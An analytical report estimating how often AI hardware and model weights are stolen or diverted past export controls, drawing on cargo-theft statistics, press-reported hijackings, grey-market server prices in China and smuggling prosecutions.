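# How likely theft or diversion of AI hardware and model weights is, and what incident data shows

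## What counts as theft or diversion, and what a likelihood must specify

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, which data-centre operators link into clusters. Months of training on a cluster produce the model weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model.

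Criminals target both AI chips and model weights. Thieves stole two truckloads of data-centre hardware in California in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have charged people with smuggling servers into China, GZERO Media reports. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently. Insurers, shippers, AI developers and governments would like to know how likely the next such loss is, but any estimate depends on what the estimator chose to count.

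### Three targets

Top-end chips are usually sold in servers with eight accelerators. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). The previous model, with eight B200s, weighs close to 150 kg in its packaging and is about the size of a large suitcase, according to a 2025 Financial Times investigation cited in the Croatian magazine Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*. GZERO Media describes refrigerator-sized machines that weigh several thousand pounds, which are probably full racks rather than single servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to argue that such machines were too big to smuggle. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 of them,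 worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.

An installed cluster of a thousand eight-chip servers is too large to steal whole. At the weights and prices above, it would weigh about 150 tonnes and cost about $550 million. Thieves can still take single servers or components, and an operator can resell the equipment to a buyer whom the rules exclude. Older equipment can still be valuable enough to steal or divert. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000.

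RAND put the storage of a frontier model's weights at terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives. (A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its day.) RAND considers that size a help to the defender, since copying terabytes is easier to notice or block than copying a short document. The weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

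For counting incidents, the most important difference between hardware theft and weight theft is that hardware theft is easier to notice. When a server disappears, a customer is still waiting for it and the owner has a claim to file. Copying weights leaves the original file intact, so the developer learns of the theft only if its logs show the copying, the copy turns up somewhere, or the thief talks. A year with no known weight thefts may therefore have included some that nobody noticed.

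Diversion, which means moving lawfully bought hardware to a user or country that the rules forbid, is also hard to detect, because neither the seller nor the buyer has lost anything to report. Cases mostly surface because somebody looks for them. For example, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It traced university purchases, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a large chip importer that US authorities were already scrutinising.

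### Export controls and the price gap

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to what it calls countries of concern. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, explains that the restriction also covers companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. BIS has said the purpose is to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In November 2026 it added licence requirements for certain chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it feared the chips would be shipped onward. Under these rules, a Malaysian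 company that resells its servers to Shanghai, which would otherwise be ordinary trade, commits an offence under US law. The resale is still legal in China, where GZERO Media notes that local vendors are free to sell the chips.

The controls also raise the price of what gets through. Reuters tracked the Chinese price of the eight-chip B300 server through the first half of 2026, as did the Financial Times, whose tracking Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. For November, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays what three resellers told the South China Morning Post, while Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* cover prices quoted by traders and in online listings.

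| When | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | China as a multiple of US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | eight B200s | about $500,000 | about $330,000 (implied) | 1.5 | Bug |
| Late 2025 | eight B300s | 4 million yuan ($589,000) | about $500,000 | 1.2 | The Standard, Thubron |
| April 2026 | eight B300s | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | eight B300s | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2 to 2.8 | Thubron, Tom's Hardware |
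| November 2026 | eight B300s | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 | Freedom Bunker |
| November 2026 | eight B300s | $3 million to $3.4 million | about $550,000 | 5 to 6 | Ferreira, Hindustan Times |

The last two rows give the same Chinese price but different US prices, because the South China Morning Post based its US price on third-party listings. The Chinese prices are also doubtful, since nobody has verified the listings and Hindustan Times reports a warning from people in the trade that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate that Chinese prices are several times the US price.

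The price gap affects diverters and thieves differently. A diverter has to buy the server first, so the gap is the whole margin before freight and bribes. It was perhaps $90,000 a server in late 2025 and $1.8 million a year later, twenty times as much, even using the highest US price. A thief pays nothing for the server, and the Chinese price rose about fivefold over the same period. The kind of buyer available to thieves also changed. Stolen cargo normally sells at a steep discount, Tom's Hardware points out, but buyers on China's grey market already do without the maker's help, since Nvidia refuses to service or support diverted systems. To such a buyer, a stolen server is probably not worth much less than a smuggled one. A theft or diversion rate measured in 2025 therefore reflects far weaker incentives than those of late 2026.

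### Where theft ends

Theft means taking hardware, or copying weights, without the owner's consent. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments end up overseas, so a hijacked server that reaches Shenzhen could be counted as both theft and diversion. The simplest way to avoid counting it twice is to classify each case by how the goods left their lawful owner, which makes the hijacked server a theft.

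News coverage often reports weight theft alongside unauthorised use of a model, for instance through a stolen password or an account opened under a false name. The two should be counted separately. An unauthorised user gets answers from the model, but the weights stay on the developer's machines and the developer can shut the account. RAND's work on weight security excludes misuse of legitimate APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model.

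The other is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original more or less well, and the imitator still has to pay for training. There is a case for counting distillation if the worry is that a rival acquires a capability, because it may matter little whether the rival copied the weights or imitated the model's behaviour. But distillation needs only access to a model's answers, which developers sell to the public, while copying weights means getting inside the developer's systems or recruiting someone who works there. The two differ in frequency and in the defences they require, so a combined rate would describe neither. RAND's scope is "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, which is wider than copying alone, so anyone who borrows an estimate framed in RAND's terms should check which of the three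 it covers.

Hardware diversion can likewise be confused with renting. A company that cannot buy accelerators can rent time on somebody else's, which lawyers call remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. Since 19 November 2026, chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world have needed a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if their use changes. Renting is not diversion, even where it is illegal, because no hardware moves. An analyst who counts illegal renting as diversion will see a jump in November 2026 only because the law began to forbid more.

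### What an estimate must state

A usable estimate of theft or diversion must define the event being counted, because an attempt is different from a completed theft and one case can cover many machines. GZERO Media counts roughly six smuggling cases brought by the US Justice Department. In one of them, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of routing $510 million worth of servers to China, which would be more than 900 servers at $550,000 each. The charges are allegations, and any count should make clear whether it includes them.

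A likelihood must also specify a population, such as every accelerator Nvidia sells or the truckloads that leave one warehouse. For weights, the population is the developers who keep theirs private, because, as RAND observes, securing particular copies has no value once a company has published the model. The likelihood must also specify a period, because prices and rules both shifted sharply within 2026, and a class of thief. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity by their resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. A laboratory that would almost certainly keep out amateurs may have little chance against the most capable states.

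The estimate also has to specify whether it includes undetected incidents. If only a quarter of thefts become known, the rate calculated from known cases is a quarter of the true rate. Owners' records of stolen hardware should be nearly complete, but public records are less reliable. WIRED, for example, could not confirm the California hijackings with any of the five law enforcement agencies it asked. Nobody has measured what share of weight thefts become known.

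### From a rate to a probability

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an incident, measured in whatever unit fits, such as shipments, dollars of goods shipped, facility-years (one site for one year) or developer-years. The rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. If a hundred warehouses suffer two thefts in a year, the exposure is 100 facility-years and the rate is 0.02 per facility-year.

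A rate becomes a probability through the formula

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where P is the chance of at least one incident in the period. To see where it comes from, cut the period into n short slices, each with a chance of (rate × time)/n of an incident. The chance that nothing happens in any slice is (1 − (rate × time)/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−rate × time). P is what remains. For one of the warehouses over five years, rate × time is 0.1 and P is 9.5%. A company that owns ten such warehouses has ten times the exposure, so its chance of at least one theft over the same five years is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

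The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one incident does not make another more likely. Neither assumption fits theft well, because thieves respond to prices and tend to reuse methods that work. In both California hijackings, the motor carrier numbers involved had recently changed hands.

Thieves can steal AI chips often even if a given shipment rarely goes missing, because so many chips are shipped. Verisk CargoNet, which collects theft reports from the freight industry, estimated losses from supply-chain theft of every kind in the United States and Canada at $304.6 million for the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up 21% on the quarter before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That implies revenue of about $89 billion in the earlier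 quarter, which ran from late April to late July.

If all the stolen cargo had been Nvidia hardware, at $550,000 a server, thieves would have taken about 550 servers in three months, or six a day. Most people would call that frequent. But Nvidia's $89 billion in revenue would buy about 160,000 servers at that price, so thieves would have taken only about one in 290. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue is worldwide and the losses are North American. If only half the hardware went to North America, the share would be one in 145. The true share is probably much lower, because most stolen cargo is not AI hardware. A police force deciding how many detectives to assign needs to know the number stolen per day, while a company insuring one load needs to know the share stolen.

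## Theft of accelerators and servers from trucks, warehouses and data centres

Nobody publishes a register of stolen AI hardware, so a count has to start from general cargo theft. Most news coverage relies on totals for the United States and Canada from CargoNet, a network run by the insurance-data company Verisk.

| Period | Events | Estimated losses | Losses per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,607 | $454 million | $126,000 |
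| 2025 | 3,594 | $725 million | $202,000 |
| First quarter 2026 | 767 | $132 million | $172,000 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 677 | $305 million | $450,000 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 547 | $230 million | $421,000 |

The annual figures come from Verisk (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports the first quarter's losses, and *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the number of events that quarter. A separate Verisk release (2026) covers the second quarter.

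Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the number of events fell 29% while losses rose 75%. Verisk attributes this to thieves stealing less often but choosing more valuable loads, especially metals and enterprise computing equipment. That may well be right, but the loss figures depend heavily on how Verisk fills gaps in the reports it receives.

### How CargoNet estimates losses

Not every event in CargoNet's data is a theft. Verisk recorded 3,594 events in 2025 but only 2,646 confirmed cargo thefts, so calling them all thefts overstates the count by about a third. In the second quarter of 2026, it classified 378 of the 677 events as thefts and 158 as fictitious pickups, in which a thief collects a load by deception, for example by posing as the legitimate carrier. Verisk did not break down the other 141.

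Many owners never tell CargoNet what a stolen load was worth. In its release for the second quarter of 2025, Verisk (2025) explained that it applies an average value to incidents with no reported one. The annual total fits the same method:

2,646 confirmed thefts × $273,990 average value = $725.0 million

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are also consistent. Dividing the $304.6 million total by the $564,009 average gives about 540 thefts, close to the 536 events that Verisk classified as theft or fictitious pickup.

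Filling in missing values with the average gives the largest thefts extra weight. Suppose thieves steal 540 loads and 300 owners report a value. One $30 million theft among those 300 raises the average by $100,000 and the estimated total by $54 million. Verisk warned that a few multimillion-dollar losses had pulled up the second-quarter average. Any theft without a reported value, even a trailer of frozen fish, would have added that average, $564,009, to the total.

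The average could also be too low, if the victims of the biggest thefts are the ones who do not report values. Verisk did not state in its second-quarter release how many owners gave a value, so outsiders cannot correct for either bias.

### Late reports and a revised total

CargoNet's counts keep growing after publication because some owners report late. By 12 January 2025 it had recorded 3,607 events for 2024. NBC Los Angeles' *Cargo thieves are attacking the U.S. supply chain at alarming rates* gave 3,798 for the same year, and by July 2026 Rogelberg was quoting 3,854, 7% more than the first count. Rogelberg compared that number with the 3,594 events of 2025 and reported a decline, but the 2025 count included only reports received by 12 January 2026. Verisk compares each year's count as of the following 12 January, and on that basis the number of events hardly changed, from 3,607 to 3,594.

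The figures for the third quarter of 2025 are harder to explain. In October 2025, Verisk (2025) reported 772 events and losses of $111.9 million, but a year later CargoNet put losses for the same three months at $205.1 million. Whether losses surged in the third quarter of 2026 depends on which figure is used, because that quarter's $230.1 million is double the original but only 12% above the revised one.

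Late reports probably do not explain the change. For its second-quarter comparisons in 2026, Verisk counted only reports received by 27 July of each year, so that reports had the same time to arrive in both years. If it did the same for the third quarter, the comparison would have left out any reports that reached CargoNet after October 2025.

A change in how missing values were treated would explain the revision better, without any new thefts. In the original release, the average stolen load was worth $336,787, a figure that *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft* (Guthrie, 2025) also reports. Dividing the original total of $111.9 million by that average gives 332 loads, fewer than half of the 772 events, so the total probably covered only loads whose owners had given a value. Multiplying the same average by 609 loads gives the revised total of $205.1 million. Those 609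 loads would be 79% of the events, and the equivalent share in the second quarter of 2026 was 80%.

This is an inference from arithmetic that Verisk has not confirmed. Late valuations may also have contributed to the $93 million increase. In September 2025 a man posing as a driver collected a trailer of data-centre equipment in Salt Lake City. *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* (Frankel, Washington Post, 2026) valued the load at $31 million. If CargoNet learned that value only after October, this load would explain a third of the increase.

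The published 2025 total of $725 million is some further evidence that the original third-quarter figure of $112 million was too low. Losses were about $132 million in the first quarter and $136 million in the second. If third-quarter losses were $112 million, fourth-quarter losses would have to be about $346 million, more than in any quarter in the table above. A third-quarter figure of $205 million brings that down to about $253 million.

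### A second database that disagrees

Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring, recorded 605 cargo thefts in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the first quarter and 5% fewer than a year earlier (*United States Q2-2026 Cargo Theft Report*). CargoNet's count fell 14% from the first quarter and 26% from a year earlier. CargoNet includes Canada, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two databases do not show whether cargo theft became less frequent in 2026.

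Overhaul's and CargoNet's counts agreed more closely for 2024. Overhaul's average of 185 thefts a month, reported in FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*, comes to 2,220 for the year, against CargoNet's 2,243 confirmed thefts. Both databases could still be missing the same unreported thefts. Several experts told CNBC, whose investigation NBC Los Angeles republished, that true losses were close to $1 billion a year or more, roughly double CargoNet's estimate for 2024. FreightWaves attributed a figure of more than $1 billion for that year to CargoNet itself, which does not match the $454 million implied by Verisk's own numbers.

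US police records cannot show how often AI hardware is stolen. Techstrong.it reports that the country has no single national category for cargo theft, so one police force may record a stolen trailer as vehicle theft and another as a property crime.

### Thefts of AI hardware, case by case

Verisk published a count of food and drink thefts for 2025 (708) but none for computing equipment, so an analyst counting thefts of AI hardware has to compile a list from press reports. The main risk is counting the same theft more than once.

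In July 2025, a thief in Reno hitched a loaded trailer to his truck in a warehouse yard with no fence or guards and drove away. FreightWaves valued the load at about $15 million, citing an unnamed source, while the police at first said that the loss was unknown. Frankel later cited a police report that listed $9.5 million of Apple products and $6 million of AMD chips. FreightCaviar's *Cargo Theft* repeats a total of $18.3 million for eight thefts from Ceva Logistics, which managed the shipment, including the Reno theft. Adding the three figures would count the Reno load three times and give $49 million, when Ceva's losses were about $18 million. Only the AMD chips could be AI hardware, and neither Frankel nor FreightWaves specified whether they were accelerators or ordinary processors.

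WIRED and NBC News may also have described the same two thefts. WIRED's Paresh Dave and Aarian Marshall, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026), described two trucks that left Silicon Valley for Southern California and disappeared after other drivers struck their escort vehicles. NBC News described two trucks that vanished after collisions with their escorts. One was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia, and the other $10 million of server-rack components to Texas, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*.

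WIRED and NBC were probably describing the same two thefts, in which case the combined loss is $23 million, not $46 million. Both interviewed the same investigator, Gerardo Pachuca. Their accounts give different destinations, but a truck from Silicon Valley to Georgia or Texas could easily pass through Southern California, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* places the $13 million theft near the Mojave Desert.

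In 2025, police in the Bay Area cities of Fremont and Union City investigated burglaries involving more than $7.5 million of Nvidia products, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026). Rogelberg describes the theft of more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, within a day of their scheduled delivery to Supermicro. That theft may account for most of the police total if it was still under investigation in 2025.

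According to 24 Kanal's *Хтось викрав обладнання Nvidia на мільйони доларів під час перевезення*, police believe the burglars travelled up from Southern California. According to Briefly's *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions*, police have linked a crew from that region to $22 million of thefts over five years, and prosecutors have charged six people. The charges concern an attempted theft from a trailer in Fremont and the theft of $100,000 of Apple watches in Ohio, neither of which was a theft of Nvidia hardware.

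Press accounts of the Oakland load give more detail than the police have released. On 29 August 2026 a truck bearing a food transport company's logo arrived on schedule, collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware and set off for Fort Worth, Texas. Investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The buyers noticed in early September that the shipment had not arrived, and Oakland police received a report on 13 September. By 9 November the police had not announced any arrests or the recovery of any hardware.

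They had also not confirmed the $11.4 million value, the type of hardware, or whether anyone had impersonated a carrier. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* nevertheless describes the goods as GPUs and the truck as an impostor. The value is at least physically plausible, since $11.4 million would buy about 21 eight-chip B300 servers at $550,000 each, or three or four per pallet.

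Descriptions of the goods can mislead even when nobody disputes them. The Salt Lake City trailer held 40 "AI server racks" and 108,230 memory modules. Overhaul puts the price of a flagship AI rack at roughly $3 million, so 40 would cost about $120 million, almost four times the reported value of the whole load. They would also weigh far more than one trailer may legally carry. The racks were probably empty frames or held much cheaper equipment, and the memory may have made up most of the load's value.

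| Date | Place | Goods and reported value | Method | Recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | California warehouse | Nvidia chips, over $7 million | warehouse theft | none reported | Rogelberg |
| 2025 | Fremont and Union City, California | Nvidia products, over $7.5 million (may include the row above) | burglary | none reported | RedState |
| July 2025 | Reno, Nevada | AMD chips, $6 million (plus $9.5 million of Apple products) | trailer theft | empty trailer | FreightWaves, Frankel |
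| September 2025 | Salt Lake City, Utah | racks and memory, $31 million | fictitious pickup | empty trailer | Frankel |
| 2026 | Reno, Nevada | data-centre equipment, $38 million | theft in transit | none reported | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | California, bound for Georgia | server equipment, $13 million | escort rammed | no | IBTimes UK, Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | California, bound for Texas | server-rack components, $10 million | escort rammed | no | IBTimes UK, Tom's Hardware |
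| August 2026 | Oakland, California | unidentified Nvidia hardware, $11.4 million | theft in transit, possibly fictitious pickup | no | RedState |
| September 2026 | Fremont, California | two decoy trailers of sand | trailer theft | both trailers | RedState |
| September 2026 | São Paulo airport, Brazil | Nvidia consumer graphics cards, $470,000 | warehouse theft, staff suspected | one card traced | Tom's Hardware |

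The last two rows are borderline cases. The Fremont thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia's name on it, that held about 40,000 pounds of sand. The case belongs in a count of attempted thefts of AI hardware but not in a count of losses. The goods stolen in São Paulo were GeForce RTX 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells to gamers. They can run smaller AI models but are not usually counted as accelerators in this field. There was evidently a market for them in Brazil, since one card appeared on a local classifieds site for more than $6,000, with its serial number visible in the photographs.

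The losses in the table add up to about $117 million, excluding São Paulo, the sand and the Apple products, and counting the Bay Area burglaries as one group. The Nvidia chips that disappeared on their way to Supermicro are the most likely to have been data-centre accelerators. The public descriptions of most other cases are too vague to tell. There might therefore be only one case in a strict count of confirmed accelerator thefts, but many more if other data-centre equipment is included. In April 2026, for example, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules bound from Mississippi to Texas, according to TechSpot.

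None of the coverage mentions any of that $117 million being recovered, but police have recovered some cheaper equipment. Southern California authorities seized $4 million of cargo in May 2026, including cooling equipment for data centres, TechSpot reports. Los Angeles police found $2.7 million of bitcoin-mining computers, according to Briefly, and Tom's Hardware adds $550,000 of network switches destined for Meta. Near Chicago, investigators found two trailers because a tracker in a load of copper wire was still transmitting. Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* values the Chicago goods at $2.3 million in the subheading but $1.3 million in the text. The lower figure matches the sum of the values given for the two trailers.

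### Two estimates of the total

NBC News reported that more than $100 million of AI or data-centre equipment had been stolen since June 2026. Overhaul reported more than $150 million, based on 111 thefts between June 2025 and June 2026, according to Hatzis in *AI cargo thefts top $150 million from June 2025 to June 2026*. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* wrongly gives the Overhaul figure as the loss for "this year" and credits it to CargoNet. The two periods barely overlap, so the NBC and Overhaul figures mostly cover different thefts. If both are right, thieves took more than $250 million in about a year and a half.

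Overhaul's figures average about $1.4 million per theft, well below the value of the loads that reach national news. Its general database records roughly 600 thefts a quarter, so 111 cases in a year would be about one theft in 22. These figures partly correct for the bias in the press list above, which consists almost entirely of unusually large thefts.

Other claims by Overhaul are hard to reconcile with its total. Land Line quotes the company as finding that individual losses "now regularly exceed $30 million" and that such thefts happen weekly. A year of weekly $30 million thefts would cost $1.56 billion, ten times Overhaul's own figure. The largest theft on record, which the company put at over $100 million, would make up two-thirds of the total if it fell within the same period. Adding the Salt Lake City load would leave less than $20 million for the other 109 thefts. The record theft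 may have happened at another time, or the weekly figure may cover only a short recent burst. Overhaul also sells protection against cargo theft, which is another reason to give its case count more weight than its most dramatic statements.

The same caution applies to thieves' methods. Overhaul found deception in 92% of thefts of high-value technology, but the table above includes several plain burglaries and trailer thefts. Press coverage may over-represent break-ins because they leave camera footage. Overhaul may also classify some thefts as deception that others would not.

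### A loss rate by value

The simplest way to measure the rate of freight theft is to divide the value stolen by the value shipped, represented here by Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion in the quarter to late July 2026. Overhaul's figure of $150 million over a year is $37.5 million a quarter, or 0.04% of that revenue. NBC's figure of $100 million, if it accumulated over about five months, is $60 million a quarter, or 0.07%. Both rates are close to 0.05%, or $1 in every $2,000.

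That figure is less reliable than the agreement between the two estimates suggests. NBC's total includes copper wire, cables, memory and bitcoin-mining machines, most of which Nvidia does not sell. The losses are mostly in the United States, while Nvidia's revenue is worldwide. Nvidia's sales also grew over the year Overhaul covers, and if they averaged half of $89 billion a quarter, Overhaul's rate doubles to 0.08%. Counting other companies' sales of accelerators and servers would lower the rate.

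The following table varies the assumptions.

| Losses counted, per quarter | Value shipped, per quarter | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland load only, $11.4 million | Nvidia's data-centre revenue to late October, $107.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Overhaul's total, $37.5 million | Nvidia's data-centre revenue to late July, $89 billion | 0.04% |
| NBC's total, $60 million | the same $89 billion | 0.07% |
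| NBC's total doubled for unreported thefts, $120 million | half of $89 billion, as a guess at North America's share | 0.27% |

The Oakland row counts only a load that press reports identify as Nvidia hardware, and the last row assumes that half of all thefts go unreported. The plausible range is about 0.01% to 0.3%. Most of that spread comes from differences in definitions and from missing data, which a longer record would not fix.

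Another weakness is that the total comes from few thefts. The four largest 2026 loads listed above add up to $72 million, so one more theft of $38 million would noticeably change any annual rate. A later part of this report covers how to put intervals around such small counts.

The 0.05% figure is still a useful starting point for an insurer, and it implies an expected loss of $5,700 on an $11.4 million load. The insurer should then adjust for the route. California had 1,218 of CargoNet's 3,594 events in 2025, about a third, and almost every large AI-hardware theft on the list started in California or a neighbouring state. The risk is above average for a load leaving the Bay Area with an unfamiliar carrier, and below average for one that never leaves a guarded airport and a guarded data centre.

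The insurer would also want to know the loss rate per journey, because chips often travel to a server maker before the finished servers travel to a data centre. The chips stolen in December 2024 were on their way to Supermicro. If a typical accelerator makes three journeys by road, a loss of 0.05% of the value sold is about 0.017% per journey.

### Equipment already installed

Public reports of thefts from running AI data centres are very scarce. The best-known thefts from working data centres took place in Iceland in the winter of 2017–18, when burglars stole about 600 bitcoin-mining computers in four break-ins. One group carried out the break-ins, so counting them as four independent events would exaggerate the rate. The case is evidence that criminals will burgle a data centre when the contents are portable and easy to use. It is only partly comparable to AI clusters, because one person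 can carry a mining computer and run it almost anywhere with cheap electricity, while an eight-chip AI server is far too heavy for one person to carry and needs specialised power and cooling.

The scarcity of reports could mean that such thefts are rare or that operators keep them quiet. Data-centre companies have a commercial reason not to publicise thefts, since they sell security to their customers, and police may record a stolen server as an ordinary burglary. Even 1,000 facility-years with no recorded thefts would not rule out a true rate of one theft per 1,000 facility-years, because at that rate there is a 37% chance of seeing none.

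A comparison with freight does rule out high rates of theft from data centres. Suppose accelerators spend two weeks on trucks and in warehouses before installation, and thieves take 0.05% of their value in that time. At the same daily risk, thieves would take 1.3% of installed equipment each year. Nvidia's data-centre sales for the two quarters to late October 2026 came to nearly $200 billion. Losing 1.3% of that hardware alone would come to $2.6 billion a year, more than three times CargoNet's estimate of losses from all cargo theft in 2025. Thefts on that scale would interrupt customers' work and produce large insurance claims, and it is hard to believe that none would become public.

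Installed equipment must therefore be far safer per day than equipment in transit, but how much safer is unclear. If its daily risk were a hundredth of the risk in transit, the annual loss would be $26 million, which a few operators could plausibly have kept quiet. The estimate also leaves out memory modules and other single components, which are easier to carry out than a server. A missing spare may look like a stock-keeping error for months.

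### Where the stolen loads go

Many accounts of these thefts assume that the hardware ends up in China, and the strongest support for this is the high prices there. Tom's Hardware reported that restricted Nvidia servers sold in China for roughly twice their American retail price in the summer of 2026. Rogelberg cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese black-market price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro workstation chip more than doubled in the first half of 2026. David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, told Rogelberg that organised rings smuggle technology to China, Russia and Iran. Investigators also believe that sales to overseas buyers are sometimes arranged before a theft.

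There is much less evidence about where particular loads went. The freight investigators who told WIRED about location signals from overseas did not publish the signals or name the loads. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American chapter of the Transported Asset Protection Association, a trade body, estimated that six or seven in ten stolen loads end up overseas, but his estimate covers every kind of cargo and all overseas destinations, not just China. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established the destination of individual stolen shipments. Olaf Groth, a Berkeley business professor quoted in much of the coverage of the Oakland theft, told ABC News that the chips "could be going to China, they could be anywhere".

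Some of the evidence cited for foreign involvement concerns where the thieves are rather than where the stolen goods go. A fraudster in Moldova, for example, can redirect a truck in California without the cargo leaving the state. Verified Carrier, a company that vets trucking firms, told NBC of suspicious activity in India, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Colombia and Moldova linked to cargo theft. CargoNet has traced groups to 32 countries, according to NBC Los Angeles.

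Police found the empty Salt Lake City trailer in Irwindale, not far from the Port of Long Beach. The location is consistent with export, but also with a sale in Los Angeles, one of the country's largest markets. Most of the goods that police have recovered were still in the United States, but this is weak evidence against export because American police rarely recover goods that have already left. Memory, cables and copper also sell readily in the United States, and the higher prices that restricted accelerators fetch in China give thieves no reason to send these other goods there. Export to China is therefore a reasonable explanation for thefts of top-end Nvidia servers, but a poor one for thefts of data-centre equipment as a whole.

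The quantities are small in either case compared with alleged smuggling. If the $100 million reported by NBC had all been eight-chip B300 servers at American prices, and every one had reached China, that would have been about 180 servers. In the Supermicro smuggling case alone, prosecutors allege shipments equal in value to more than 900 such servers.

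## Diversion of AI chips past export controls

The seller of a diverted server is paid and the buyer gets what it ordered, so nobody files the kind of loss report that CargoNet collects for stolen freight. Any total for diverted chips therefore has to be inferred.

Analysts have estimated the scale of diversion from criminal cases, trade and procurement records, and statistical models. The results range from $1.7 million for one set of procurement records to more than $10 billion for the most detailed model. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, warns against adding such figures together. They cover different things over different periods, and some chips are probably counted in more than one.

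### Prosecutions

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have brought four large cases.

| Case | Announced | Goods bought or ordered | Said to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (US) | December 2025 | $160 million | 1,776 chips, perhaps $44 million | guilty plea by one company |
| Supermicro (US) | March 2026 | about $2.5 billion | at least $510 million | charges, before the court |
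| Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers, about $70 million | 74 servers, about $40 million | charges, before the court |
| Earthmade (US) | October 2026 | over $300 million | over $300 million | charges, owner arrested |

The Supermicro figures are the easiest to misread because they cover different periods. Federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the company, a sales executive in Taiwan and a contractor. Agents arrested two of them, and the sales executive was still a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers over 2024 and 2025. The $510 million figure covers only servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege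 Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

The $510 million is therefore a minimum for the alleged scheme. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes another passage of the indictment. In it, prosecutors wrote that the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of the servers went to China through brokers. If "most" means more than half, the servers allegedly diverted were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

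Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants also allegedly kept thousands of replica servers in a warehouse to deceive government auditors. If that is true, an inspection that finds servers where they should be is weak evidence that none were diverted.

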